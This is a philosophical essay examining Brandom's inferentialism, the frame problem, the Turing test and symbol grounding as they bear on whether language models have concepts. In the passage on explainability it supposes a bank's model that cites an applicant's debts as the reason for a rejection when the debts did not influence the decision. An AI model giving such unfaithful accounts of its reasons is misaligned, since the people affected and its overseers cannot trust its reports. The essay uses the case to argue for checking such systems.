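Someone who can tell red things from green ones, call the red ones "red", and draw the right conclusions can do everything it takes to use the word "red". Brandom calls such practices PV-sufficient, meaning that the practices (P) are enough to use a vocabulary (V). A vocabulary is VP-sufficient for a practice if it is enough to describe that practice, as a good cookery book's vocabulary is for making a soufflé. Some practices are also enough for other practices, which Brandom calls PP-sufficiency. For example, anyone who can multiply, subtract and follow instructions can do everything that long division requires. He uses "necessary" in the same way, so an ability is PV-necessary for a vocabulary if nobody could use the vocabulary without it.

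These relations let Brandom explain how one vocabulary can describe the use of another without being able to translate it. For example, "here" and "now" can't be translated into names of places and times, because someone who has lost track of where they are or what time it is can know that it is raining in Pittsburgh at noon without knowing that it is raining here now. But we can explain how to use these words without using them. A speaker who is at a certain place and time, and is entitled to claim that it is raining at that place and time, may say "it is raining here now". Brandom calls a vocabulary that can specify how to use another vocabulary a pragmatic metavocabulary. A programming language has no word for tomatoes, but it might still specify everything one has to do to talk about them.

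An autonomous discursive practice is a language one could speak without speaking any other. Sailing terms could not be such a language, since one needs a lot of ordinary language to learn and use them. In *Extending the Project of Analysis* (2007), the first of the lectures, Brandom denies that observation reports alone could make up such a language. People who called out "red" at red things and never drew any conclusion from it would be doing no more than the parrot does. He therefore holds that asserting and inferring are PV-necessary for any autonomous vocabulary.

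### From long division to artificial intelligence

In the second lecture, *Elaborating Abilities* (2007), Brandom treats an automaton, an idealised computing machine, as a way of combining simple abilities into complex ones. His example is long division. To divide 952 by 7, you find the largest multiple of 7 that is no bigger than 9, which is 7 × 1. You write down 1, subtract 7 from 9, and bring down the 5 to make 25. The largest multiple is now 7 × 3, so you write down 3, subtract 21, and bring down the 2 to make 42. This is 7 × 6, so you write down 6, and the answer is 136.

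Long division requires only multiplying, subtracting, and either going on to the next instruction or going to a different one depending on the result of a yes-or-no test. Brandom calls building a complex ability from simpler ones in this way algorithmic elaboration. He also requires that one could have each of the simpler abilities without having the complex one. Long division meets this requirement because children can multiply and subtract before they have heard of division. Without the requirement, one could "analyse" the ability to talk into the ability to talk in the morning and the ability to talk in the afternoon.

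Some abilities probably can't be broken down in this way. Giovagnoli's *Computational Aspects of Autonomous Discursive Practices* gives the examples of telling colours apart and wiggling one's index finger, which we don't do by doing something else. An engineer can still build a machine by taking these abilities as starting points and supplying a camera and a motor.

Brandom calls his version of the artificial intelligence project pragmatic AI. It is the claim that some autonomous discursive practice can be algorithmically elaborated from abilities that non-speakers could have. If this is true, a programming language can specify an algorithm that combines those abilities into a practice sufficient for using a vocabulary. A programming language would then be a pragmatic metavocabulary for a whole language.

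Classical AI, which John Haugeland named "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to explicit rules. A pocket calculator shows why this view was attractive. Its circuits respond only to the electrical forms of the numerals, but engineers have arranged the rules so that the results are true. Haugeland's slogan for the idea was "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where syntax means the forms of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics means what they stand for.

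Brandom drops the claim that thinking is symbol manipulation. His simple abilities can include recognising a ripe tomato or picking one up, which are not operations on symbols. Talking does involve symbols, but that doesn't mean a talking machine has to work by manipulating symbols internally. GOFAI is therefore just one version of the project that interests Brandom, and its failure wouldn't show that the others must fail.

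### Why Brandom accepts the Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed counting a machine as intelligent if people could not tell its typed conversation from a person's. Brandom accepts this test because he thinks sapience is the ability to use an autonomous vocabulary. Anything that could really keep up its side of any conversation would have that ability, whatever its internal mechanism. Brandom can therefore accept the test and still reject the classical theory of what that mechanism must be.

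This also separates him from John Searle, who thinks that intelligence depends on consciousness. In an interview, *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle* (Frápolli and Wischin, 2019), Brandom said that he saw no reason in principle why electronic computers could not be discursive creatures. He thinks apes do not qualify because, although he grants that they follow norms, he sees no evidence that they track commitments and entitlements separately. He draws a sharp line between sapient and non-sapient creatures, based on the structure of their practices.

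Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test. This is evidence that they have the ability Brandom cares about, but not proof, because a few minutes of chat cover very little of what speakers can talk about. A failure in the second hour of conversation would also count against the machine.

Brandom's objection to machines also differs from the best-known philosophical one, which is Hubert Dreyfus's. Dreyfus argued that intelligence rests on bodily skill, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle or how close to stand to a stranger, and that people don't exercise such skills by following rules. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Brandom explained that Haugeland, developing Dreyfus's ideas, criticised GOFAI for implausibly requiring programmers to make explicit everything implicit in such skills. Pragmatic AI doesn't require this. If balancing on a bicycle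 is one of the simple abilities, the machine only has to be able to do it, and nobody has to state how. Brandom told Marshall that he too was sceptical about pragmatic AI, but for quite different reasons. His doubts concern reasoning, particularly what speakers do when they learn something new.

### The argument from updating

A speaker who learns a new fact has to work out which of their beliefs it affects. Brandom's argument that this is a problem for AI can be set out as follows:

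1. Every autonomous discursive practice includes asserting and inferring.
2. Most everyday inferences are good only in some circumstances. A speaker who makes one has to be able to tell, at least roughly, which further facts would spoil it and which would not.
3. Every new fact changes countless properties of other things, and almost any of these could matter to some inference. The speaker must therefore ignore nearly all of them while remaining able to consider any one of them when it matters.
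4. Nobody can ignore something, in this sense, unless they could also attend to it.
5. Most of these properties are complex and relational, and only creatures with a language can attend to them, because it takes a language to build new descriptions out of old ones.
6. So only something that already talks can do the sorting that inference requires.
7. Pragmatic AI has to start with abilities that non-speakers could have. So there is no reason to expect that anyone could algorithmically elaborate the ability to talk from them.

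The third premise relies on Jerry Fodor's example of the "fridgeon", which he defined as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. By switching on his fridge, he turned every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. A machine that went through all its beliefs about particles to check whether this mattered would never get anything else done. It can't avoid the problem by ignoring every strange relational property, because some of them can matter a great deal, such as a biscuit's being within two metres of somebody with a nut allergy.

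Computer scientists call this difficulty the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, illustrate it with two colleagues, Alan and Beto, in a bar after work. A programmer might begin with the rule that Alan may suggest a beer. But he shouldn't if they are going back to work, unless the work is easy. He also shouldn't if Beto has a history of alcoholism and has just said that he hasn't had a drink for two months, unless Beto adds that he is happy with water while Alan has a beer. The exceptions seem endless, and each can have its own exceptions.

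The programmer could instead write a separate script for each type of situation, but then the machine has to recognise which type it is in. In another of their examples, some friends take a man out for a birthday dinner, and the restaurant has run out of prawn stew. They should probably go somewhere else if the present was to be his favourite dish, prawn stew, but they can stay if the present was that they would pay the bill. The right script depends on what matters about the evening, but the script was supposed to determine that.

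Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that no algorithm can choose the right frame in general. Their examples show that hand-written rules work badly, but an algorithm doesn't have to be a list of rules that somebody thought of. They themselves allow that algorithms nobody can fully specify might guide people from one frame to another.

They also use the frame problem to argue against Brandom. On their reading, he needs ordinary practices to consist of algorithms, because otherwise no metavocabulary could make those practices explicit. This seems to be a stronger claim than he needs. In the chapter on AI, he questions the thesis that talking can be broken down into algorithms. His own view of logical words requires only that people who can already make inferences have all the abilities they need to learn to use "if". That could be true even if there were no algorithm for making the inferences.

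### Do you have to talk to ignore a fridgeon?

Brandom rightly does not present the argument as conclusive. Even if one accepts the first six premises, the last step is weak. He says there is "no reason at all to expect" the elaboration to succeed, because non-speakers have no access to the properties in question. But someone who can only multiply and subtract has no access to quotients either, and long division gives them that access. Algorithmic elaboration is interesting because it combines abilities to produce new ones that none of them provides alone. Brandom would need to show that it can't produce this particular ability.

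The fifth premise is even more doubtful. Animals that don't speak can sort some relational properties. A dog may get excited when its owner picks up the lead, but stay in its basket if the owner is wearing office shoes. It treats the shoes as breaking the link between the lead and a walk, and takes no notice of the colour of the owner's tie. Brandom can reply that this is a tiny range of cases and that the dog could never consider fridgeons, which is surely true. But the dog's behaviour makes the difference between dogs and speakers look more like one of degree than his argument allows.

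Machines cause more trouble for the premise. According to Brandom, speakers have access to strange relational properties because they can combine expressions. But a computer can combine expressions without talking in his sense. An ordinary database can find every customer who has bought the same book as somebody living on the same street as the shop's oldest supplier, and nobody thinks the database is making claims or giving reasons. If it has access to "fridgeon"-like properties, that access doesn't depend on taking part in a discursive practice.

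Brandom has a good reply here, which rests on the difference between picking out a property and knowing what follows from it. He pointed out to Marshall that a red Winesap apple is ripe but a red blackberry is not. One can't work this out by adding what follows from "red" to what follows from "blackberry". The database can find every red blackberry in the warehouse without being able to infer that they are unripe. This seems to me the real difficulty in the argument, but premise 5 describes a different one.

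 Access to the properties comes cheaply. What is hard is knowing when they matter.

Brandom's later description of the problem relies less on access. He told Frápolli and Wischin that a reasoner must not worry about extra premises that might spoil an inference until somebody brings them "out onto the table". That fits his view that speakers have entitlement by default. On this description, people do much of the sorting together. Alan can suggest a beer without considering every possible objection, because Beto can tell him if there is one. A machine in a conversation would get the same help, though it would still have to recognise a good objection.

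In a small enough world, designers can do the sorting themselves. Brandom mentioned to Marshall that scorekeeping was the basis for the AI in one version of the computer game *The Sims*. The game's characters meet only the kinds of fact that its designers put there, so this doesn't solve the frame problem, but it suggests that scorekeeping isn't the hard part.

### Elaboration by training

If talking requires sorting what matters, and sorting what matters requires talking, it is hard to see how the child at the table, who couldn't talk two or three years ago, ever learned to. Brandom's explanation is that training can also lead from one practice to another. Sarkar (2018), in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, gives the example of someone who can draw a passable stick figure and learns to draw a passable person. Teachers achieve this by demonstration, practice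 and correction, without needing a recipe that breaks the new skill down into the old one.

Brandom credits this idea to the later Wittgenstein, who kept returning to the contingent fact that training can bring creatures like us from one set of abilities to another. A parrot that is shown as many tomatoes as a child is, and corrected just as patiently, will not start asking for reasons. So Brandom can say that children become speakers through training, without any algorithm that builds speech from their earlier abilities.

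Perini-Santos and Barth find this vague. Brandom says that the results of training depend on biology, psychology and the particular teacher and pupil, but he doesn't explain how training gets children past the frame problem. The complaint is fair, although he could reasonably leave the explanation to psychologists.

They also accuse him of conflating two relations. In their view, algorithmic elaboration produces a practice for describing another practice, whereas training takes people from one practice to another on the same level, as from adding to multiplying. But long division, Brandom's standard example of algorithmic elaboration, doesn't describe multiplication; it is arithmetic on the same level. The important difference between elaboration and training is whether there is a recipe for getting from one practice to the other.

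### What this means for trained networks

Perini-Santos and Barth see a likeness between training as Brandom describes it and the training of neural networks. A network's rules come from the data through training instead of being written by hand, and they include many connections too weak for a programmer to notice, such as one feature making another 1.3% more likely. A network trained on enough stories about colleagues in bars could handle far more variations than any script.

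They still deny that this solves the frame problem. They argue that in a network the problem becomes how to control which information reaches which units. Their example is a set of image classifiers that learned to recognise elephants by skin texture and failed when only the outline was visible. These classifiers date from 2019, so they are poor evidence about what current language models can do. Experiments are needed to find out how well those models revise their beliefs.

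If a trained network did take part in an autonomous discursive practice, its ability would seem to involve both elaboration by training and algorithmic elaboration, though neither Brandom nor Perini-Santos and Barth address this question. The network got its ability through training, and nobody could have written down its weights beforehand. Once trained, however, it produces each word by a fixed series of multiplications, additions and comparisons, together with a random choice among likely words. Devices that can't talk can perform each of these operations. An engineer could use a printout of the weights and instructions to build a second machine that talked without ever being trained, but no one can copy a child's abilities this way.

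If that is right, Brandom's two kinds of elaboration don't exclude each other, and the updating argument can't by itself show that a trained network is not a speaker. A network that did speak would be a counterexample to the argument's conclusion, even if nobody understood how it worked. So anyone who uses the argument against language models needs an independent reason to deny that these models assert and infer.

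Brandom could reply that the multiplications are not something the network does as a speaker. A child doing long division does the multiplying and subtracting herself. When a network answers a question, its hardware multiplies, much as neurons fire when the child speaks. If only things that the speaker does can count as ingredients, then the network's arithmetic is not an algorithmic elaboration in Brandom's sense. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion a much weaker objection to AI, because the conclusion would then be compatible with a computer's talking, just as it is compatible with a brain's enabling a child to talk.

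At least one computer scientist tried to apply Brandom's ideas to learning machines before language models became well known. Sarkar connected the game of giving and asking for reasons to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each state of its environment. In Brandom's game, making one claim commits a player to others. Sarkar replaced claims with pairs of states and actions, where one pair leads to another if the environment can pass from the first state to the second. This relation captures what may happen next, but not what a claim commits a player to. A bus may go past after I strike a match, but saying that I struck the match doesn't commit me to saying that a bus will go past.

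Brandom does not appear to have said anything in print about language models. He came closest in a July 2018 interview with Frápolli and Wischin, when neural networks were already doing well at recognising images. He separated the question of whether a computer could join our discursive practices and use expressions that we have made meaningful from the question of whether a group of computers, or of programs inside one computer, could give meaning to their own messages without our help. He saw no reason in principle why either was impossible, but thought the second much more challenging. He said computers were already "second-class members" of our community, since we rely on them as reporters to extend our senses.

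A language model trained on human writing is a candidate for joining our practice. Even when two models exchange messages, they use words that got their meanings from people, so these exchanges are little evidence of whether machines could found a practice of their own. But children don't found one either, and if joining one is enough to make a child a speaker, Brandom needs some other reason to treat a machine differently.

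In the same interview, he said the biggest technical challenge was that our reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can spoil a good inference. He doubted that neural networks were suited to such reasoning, but added that "it remains to be seen". He also complained that nobody had a good formal representation of it. His 2024 book with Hlobil supplies one, using ranges of robustness. The challenge remains, because the theory describes which implications are good but doesn't provide a practical way for a speaker or a machine to find out.

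### Giovagnoli's proposal

In *Representation, Analytic Pragmatism and AI*, a short 2013 paper, Giovagnoli hoped to use this machinery more constructively. Giovagnoli looks for a position between strong AI, which the paper associates with Haugeland, and Dreyfus's view that AI can't explain human capacities. (Haugeland is an odd choice, since Brandom describes him as a critic of GOFAI.) The proposal is that analytic pragmatism can support a form of weak AI, which uses computers to study and simulate thinking without crediting them with minds, and can explain "a notion of representation common to human and artificial agents".

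Giovagnoli takes most of the paper's materials from Brandom, including the relations between practices and vocabularies, the idea of breaking abilities down algorithmically, and the view that representation is a matter of inference. Giovagnoli also adopts his claim that any system with an autonomous vocabulary must be able to respond to some sentences as claims it is disposed to assert, and to some moves between sentences as inferences it is disposed to endorse.

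Giovagnoli departs from Brandom over what to do about updating. Giovagnoli quotes Brandom's conclusion that there is no reason to expect non-speakers' abilities to add up to ours, but suggests that we could still begin with the simplest cases of intelligence. The paper ends by proposing to use analytic pragmatism to study inferential capacities "connected with logical laws common to human and artificial agents". *Computational Aspects of Autonomous Discursive Practices* goes a little further, treating Brandom's thesis that only talkers can attend to complex relational properties as a way of describing different practices rather than as a claim that human practices come first.

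The research programme is sensible, but it doesn't yet provide a notion of representation that covers both humans and machines. Humans and theorem provers share logical laws, but those laws don't supply that notion, at least for an inferentialist like Brandom. A theorem prover can infer "p" from "p and q" without "p" being about anything. On Brandom's account, "the tomato is red" is about a tomato partly because of material inferences and links to perception, which theorem provers lack.

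Giovagnoli also finds that both humans and machines respond reliably to their environment. But thermostats do too, and Giovagnoli agrees with Brandom that this isn't enough for concepts. The ability to tell which circumstances spoil a material inference would be enough, but Brandom doubted that anyone could build it from what non-speakers can do. To turn the programme into a common notion, one would have to show that some machine has this ability with sentences about tomatoes and matches as well as with logical formulas.

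In 2013 no machine was a very good candidate for meaning anything. Language models are much better candidates, and the two abilities Giovagnoli takes from Brandom are stated in a way that favours them, since both concern only what a system is disposed to do. We can test a model's dispositions by giving it sentences and inferences and seeing which it accepts. But Brandom offers these abilities as necessary for having a language, and the scorekeeping account in *Making It Explicit* also requires a speaker to be responsible for what it asserts.

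## The case that language models meet the inferential standard

A current language model will correctly tell a user whether a red tomato could also be green all over, or whether a match will light under water, and will give a sensible explanation. If having a concept means being able to make the right inferences, these answers are evidence that the model has the concepts *red* and *match*. The philosopher Ryan Simonelli, a member of Brandom and Hlobil's research group, argues that language models have concepts, which would make them sapient, in Brandom's sense, without being sentient.

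### Concepts learned from text

Simonelli presented this argument in Zürich in September 2025, at a conference whose website, *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism* (2025), summarises it. It has roughly these steps:

1. Having a concept consists in having mastered its role in inference.
2. This is true of every concept, so it applies to *red* as well as to *and*.
3. Training on nothing but text can be enough to master such roles.
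4. Language models have had this training and have mastered the roles of a great many words.
5. So language models have concepts and are sapient.
6. Language models are not sentient, so they are sapient without being sentient.

The first two premises apply inferentialism to all concepts. A more cautious inferentialist might accept that inference fixes the meaning of "and" and "seven" but think that the meaning of "red" also depends on experience of colours. On that view, a model trained on text could have the concepts of arithmetic but lack most everyday concepts.

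The third premise is more plausible than it may sound, because developers train a model to predict words, and good predictions often depend on inference. Suppose a story reads, "She struck the match, but the box had been in a puddle all night, so". A network that always expected a flame would predict the next words badly. So would one that took every added detail, such as the box's being blue, as a reason for the match to fail. Nobody has listed the circumstances that spoil an inference, but the network has to become sensitive to them to reduce its error over a huge number of such passages, and that is close to learning the inference's range of counterfactual robustness.

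Text also contains mistakes. Many people have written that whales are fish, and a network could learn to infer the same. But people have also corrected one another in writing, asked for evidence and taken back claims. So the training text records inferences and a good deal of scorekeeping, which gives a model some chance of learning which inferences people treat as good.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill had already defended a similar conclusion in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They use the causal notion of conceptual role, on which a state gets its meaning from its relations to a system's other states, and argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way. Their claim is easier to defend than Simonelli's because they don't have to show that any norms apply to a model. But they face the causal theorist's difficulty in explaining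 what a model gets wrong when it takes whales for fish.

The fourth premise is empirical, and a few correct answers about tomatoes are not enough to establish it. André Freitas, who also spoke in Zürich, judged that language models are quite good at material inferences, though he thought the notion needed a more precise definition.

Critics deny that the conclusion follows even if the premise is true. Bahareh Izadi argued at the same conference that models can't undertake commitments, and *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes contributing to communication from participating in the inferential game. Simonelli's supporters could answer that knowing a game is different from having standing in it, since a chess player banned from every tournament still knows how a bishop moves.

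### Reasons from an opaque network

Sellars called the practice of justifying what one says, and being able to do so, the space of reasons. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues that any system belongs there if it can play Brandom's game of giving reasons for its own claims and asking others for theirs. On this view, a network's complexity doesn't exclude it, even though the engineers who train a large network usually can't say in detail how it arrives at a particular answer.

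This fits Brandom's account well. When Ben challenges Ann about the mushroom, he wants to hear about gills or Dora's expertise. A complete description of Ann's neurons would not answer him, and he has no reason to doubt that she has made a claim just because he cannot read her neurons.

Marchettoni thinks this view reopens the debate about whether algorithms need to be explainable. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's debts as the reason. The applicant can dispute that reason, which would be hard to do with a printout of ten billion weights. But the debts may have had no influence on the decision. The same could be true of a clerk who rejects somebody out of prejudice and then mentions their debts. We would still think the clerk was able to give reasons, but we would want somebody to check the clerk's decisions. So even if a system can play the game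 of giving and asking for reasons, people may have good grounds for wanting to look inside it.

Whether a language model takes part in giving and asking for reasons depends largely on what counts as taking part. It would be odd to count a system as a participant if it gave excellent reasons but dropped every claim at the first sign of disapproval, or if it never asked anyone else for a reason.

### Inference, substitution and anaphora in a transformer

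Other defenders of the inferential view do look inside the network. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) compare Brandom's theory with the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They concentrate on three parts of the theory: inference, substitution and anaphora.

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of other tokens. It does this through a mechanism called attention. From each vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, and combines them as follows:

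attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The network scores how well a token's query matches the keys of the tokens it can draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses the weights to average the values. In "Ann picked the tomato because it was ripe", the query for "it" might match the key for "tomato" best, giving "tomato" a weight of 0.8. The updated vector for "it" would then contain mostly information from "tomato". Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

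Attention clearly resembles anaphora. Brandom explains a pronoun as inheriting its role from an earlier expression, and attention can carry information from "tomato" to "it". Substitution fits less well, though it has some connection with what the network does, since some attention heads copy earlier words and others make repetition less likely. Brandom defines singular terms by the inferences that remain good when one term replaces another. Nobody builds singular terms into a transformer, and the network doesn't find them by running through such inferences, so researchers look for these categories after training.

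Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between inferentialism and this "sub-symbolic" processing, in which a network works with numbers spread over many units instead of manipulating whole words or sentences. They still think inferential semantics explains language models better than its main rival, distributional semantics, which identifies a word's meaning with the contexts in which it occurs. Older distributional systems, such as Word2vec, gave each word a single vector, and subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a result near "queen". Transformers compute a new vector for a word in each context, and Arai and Tsugawa cite experiments in which such arithmetic was less accurate with transformer vectors.

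That is rather weak evidence against the distributional view, since transformers still learn their vectors from the contexts of words. Arai and Tsugawa allow that their proposal could be seen as extending that view. A better reason to bring in inference is that words with similar distributions can exclude each other. "Red" and "green" occur in many of the same contexts, but calling a tomato red all over rules out calling it green all over. A theory based only on the similarity of contexts would not explain this exclusion.

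A fit between Brandom's theory and a network's design can't show that the network means anything, though it may help explain how a system that does draw inferences manages to do it. A transformer has its attention mechanism before training, yet it outputs gibberish. Biologists also train transformers on sequences of amino acids, and nobody thinks that one amino acid is a reason for another. Piantadosi and Hill similarly hold that one can't determine meaning from a model's architecture, training data or objective, and has to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

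Arai and Tsugawa also argue by elimination. They reject truth-conditional semantics for language models partly because it would make the models' outputs meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. But critics of language models already believe the outputs are meaningless, so this argument won't persuade them. Their stronger point is that inferentialism starts with public language instead of private mental states. It therefore lets them ask what a model's sentences mean without first deciding whether the model is conscious or has intentions.

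### Truth by consensus

Arai and Tsugawa reject truth conditions as the basis of meaning and propose a consensus theory of truth for language models. Consensus theories explain truth in terms of what people agree on, or would agree on in suitable conditions. Arai and Tsugawa look for this agreement in the models' interaction with users and in training on human feedback.

In that training, people compare answers to the same question. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, by minimising

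L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

where x is the question, y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. E stands for an average over many comparisons, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, the loss for that comparison is about 0.13. If it scores it two points lower, the loss is about 2.13. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

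The formula has no term for truth. If the raters prefer a confident answer that calls a poisonous mushroom a chanterelle, the reward model reduces its loss by ranking that answer above a correct one. Raters who check their facts will make this happen less often, but they can also share a mistake.

This is a serious problem for combining the consensus theory with Brandom's account, on which no perspective has final authority. If agreement made a claim true, Ann, Ben and Dora couldn't agree about the mushroom and all be wrong. A consensus theorist can appeal to what people would agree on with unlimited time and evidence, but ordinary feedback on a chatbot's answers is a poor substitute for that.

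It is safer to say that feedback teaches a model which claims and inferences people treat as correct. That is enough for an inferentialist at this stage, because the aim is to explain how a model's sentences get their content, and a false sentence can still have content.

Arai and Tsugawa go further and describe language models as generating meaning without reference to external representations of the world. If that meant that the models' sentences represented nothing, it would not help anyone looking for a notion of representation that covers both people and machines. It would also conflict with Brandom's view that any real premise already represents something.

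### Getting from words to red things

Long-armed theories connect "red" with red things through language-entry moves, such as seeing a ball and calling it red, and language-departure (or language-exit) moves, such as picking up the red one. Sellars was reluctant to call these transitions "moves" because a move in a game takes a player from one position to another, and seeing a ball isn't a position in the game.

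In *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (2023), Simonelli uses Brandom's three grades of inferentialism to ask which of these transitions belong in a theory of meaning. The answer largely decides what a model could learn from text alone:

| View | What it holds | What follows for a model trained only on text |
|---|---|---|
| Weak inferentialism | Conceptual content requires an inferential role, but may require something else as well | It may lack the something else |
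| Strong inferentialism, as usually understood | Inferential role is enough, if it includes links to perception and action | It lacks part of the role of "red" |
| Hyper-inferentialism | Relations between claims are enough | It could learn the whole role of "red" |

Almost everyone accepts weak inferentialism, including many philosophers who explain meaning by reference. Most readers place Brandom in the second row and think hyper-inferentialism can't explain words like "red". Simonelli's argument for sapience needs something like the view in the third row, because if the role of "red" includes responding to red things, text alone can't supply all of it.

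### The symbol grounding objection

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, so the learner could follow them forever without finding out what any of them meant. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from nonsymbolic abilities, such as recognising horses and stripes by sight. Definitions that use those symbols can then give meaning to others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn that a zebra is a striped horse, and identify one on first seeing it.

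*Simulating a Dictionary with ChatGPT*, a page on Harnad's blog, describes how one might trace a path from "cat" to "dog" by looking up every content word in the definition of "cat", then every content word in those definitions, and so on. The resulting tree of definitions grows very fast but contains only words.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a related argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between the form of an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus taps the cable. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks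 how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

A current language model would give usable advice about the bear. Bender and Koller can fairly reply that the octopus had heard only two people chatting, while models train on a vast amount of text that includes advice about bears. But the story was supposed to show that the octopus's lack of meaning would eventually show in its replies. If enough text removes that practical failure, the objection has to rest on their definition of meaning, which an inferentialist doesn't accept.

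Harnad's argument is harder to dismiss. An inferentialist can point out that a dictionary contains very few inferences. A learner couldn't find out from it that people stop at red lights, that blushing suggests embarrassment, or that a red blackberry isn't ripe, but ordinary text contains all of this. Harnad could reply that ordinary text is still only a network of symbols, though a richer one. Simonelli therefore has to defend the claim that such a network can be enough for meaning.

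### The red ball

Simonelli thinks the usual way of connecting "red" with red things is circular. A strong inferentialist might propose the rule that anyone who sees a red ball is entitled to say "the ball is red". This rule is supposed to help explain what "red" means, but it uses "red" to say which balls it applies to. Inferentialists can't take that meaning for granted, because they want to explain the content of even the simplest words.

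A natural reply is that a philosopher should be able to use "red" to describe how people come to have the concept, just as a biologist can use "oxygen" to describe animals that have no idea what oxygen is. This reply works well for describing what speakers do, but less well for saying what it is for something to be red, which is what Simonelli thinks inferentialists have undertaken to do.

Simonelli's alternative is to replace the entry rule with rules for drawing conclusions about other speakers. Suppose Ben accepts that a ball is red, that the lighting is good and that the ball is in front of Ann. He can then reason as follows:

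1. Ann is positioned to see that the ball is red.
2. Ann is an adult human being, so she is probably a capable perceiver of colours. Ben would have to withdraw this if he learned that she was colour-blind.
3. So Ann sees that the ball is red.
4. Seeing is a way of knowing, so Ann knows that the ball is red.
5. So Ann is committed and entitled to the claim that the ball is red, and Ben shares her commitment.

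Ben only infers claims from other claims, yet he credits Ann with an entitlement that she got by looking, not by inferring. On Simonelli's reading, this is what Brandom meant by a "broad" notion of inference. Ann's report is broadly inferential because someone else can infer that it has authority.

A text-only model could in principle draw every one of these conclusions. It could also apply the rules to itself and conclude that, without a camera, it isn't a capable perceiver of colours. If Simonelli is right, this wouldn't prevent it from having the concept *red*, just as being colour-blind doesn't prevent someone from knowing what colour-blind people can't see.

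But the five steps require Ben to accept that the ball is red before he starts, so he can use them to explain how Ann knows its colour but not to learn the colour from her. To learn it from her, he needs to infer that the ball is red from the fact that she says "it's red" and is reliable about colours. This inference also runs between claims, so Simonelli can add it without giving anything up. A text-only model is in much the same position as Ben, since whatever information it has about particular red things comes from people who wrote about them.

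The remaining worry is that thought without contact with the world would be, in the philosopher John McDowell's phrase, "spinning in the void". Simonelli answers by separating the theory of meaning from two other theories. In a theory of knowledge, we can say that Ann is entitled to her claim because she saw the ball. In a theory of how words come to have their meanings, we can mention balls, light and brains, because these help explain why a community has the rules it has. Simonelli even thinks that nothing is really red, and that a complicated set of other properties explains why we talk as if things were.

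These answers work better for people than for machines. When Ann talks about the ball, she is one of the speakers whose eyesight connects the practice with the world, whereas a text-only model depends on other speakers for that connection. If every speaker were a text-only model, nobody could make the observations that the reliability inferences rely on. So Simonelli's defence is most convincing for a model that joins a human practice, and it gives much less support to the idea that such models could have started one.

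But people depend on others too. *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, a blog post about the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, reports his point that we can talk meaningfully about black holes or bowel cancer, which most of us have never observed first-hand, because we trust expert communities. Wolfendale thinks it at least plausible that language models pick up some content in the same way, and compares their outputs to rumours, which can mean something even though no single person stands behind them. He doesn't think that current models have beliefs or intentions, so he gives Simonelli only partial support. Text-only models also depend on others more than people do, since a person who defers to astronomers about black holes can still see the night sky, while the model defers to others about everything outside the text.

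### Can there be thought without senses?

David Chalmers's *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) defends the possibility of a "pure thinker", a being that can think although it has never had any senses. The medieval philosopher Avicenna had already imagined a man created floating in empty air, unable to see or feel even his own body, and argued that he would still be aware of his own existence. A pure thinker could perhaps also do logic and mathematics. If such a being is possible, thought doesn't require sensing, and we can't conclude that a language model doesn't think just because it has no senses.

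This conclusion is limited, and Chalmers doesn't take it to show that language models think. It also applies better to some concepts than to others. The floating man might discover that there are infinitely many primes, but it is hard to see how he could acquire the concept of a tomato.

A text-only model is better placed than the floating man because it receives a lot of information from outside, most of it from people who can see. People blind from birth can learn from conversation that red is more like orange than like blue, that it can signal danger, and that tomatoes turn red as they ripen. They can argue about colours and correct other people's mistakes. It would be odd to say that they don't know what the word "red" means, even if there is something about red that they don't know. Blind people have other senses and have handled tomatoes, so their case doesn't settle what a model could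 learn from words alone. It does suggest that someone can learn what a word like "red" means without the sense that sighted people use to learn it.

### Models with cameras and tools

Much of this debate assumes a model that has only dealt with text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since early 2023 models have become more multimodal, able to handle other inputs such as images, and are more often part of systems that use tools.

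In a typical vision-language model, one part of the network converts patches of a picture into vectors, and the language model processes these alongside the vectors for words. If a user shows the model a picture of a ball, asks what colour it is, and gets the answer "red", the transition from picture to sentence at least resembles a language-entry move. People can test the model with balls of different colours and in different lighting, and decide how far to rely on its reports. They do the same with colour detectors, but a detector can't infer that the ball isn't green, or withdraw its report when told that the lamp is orange.

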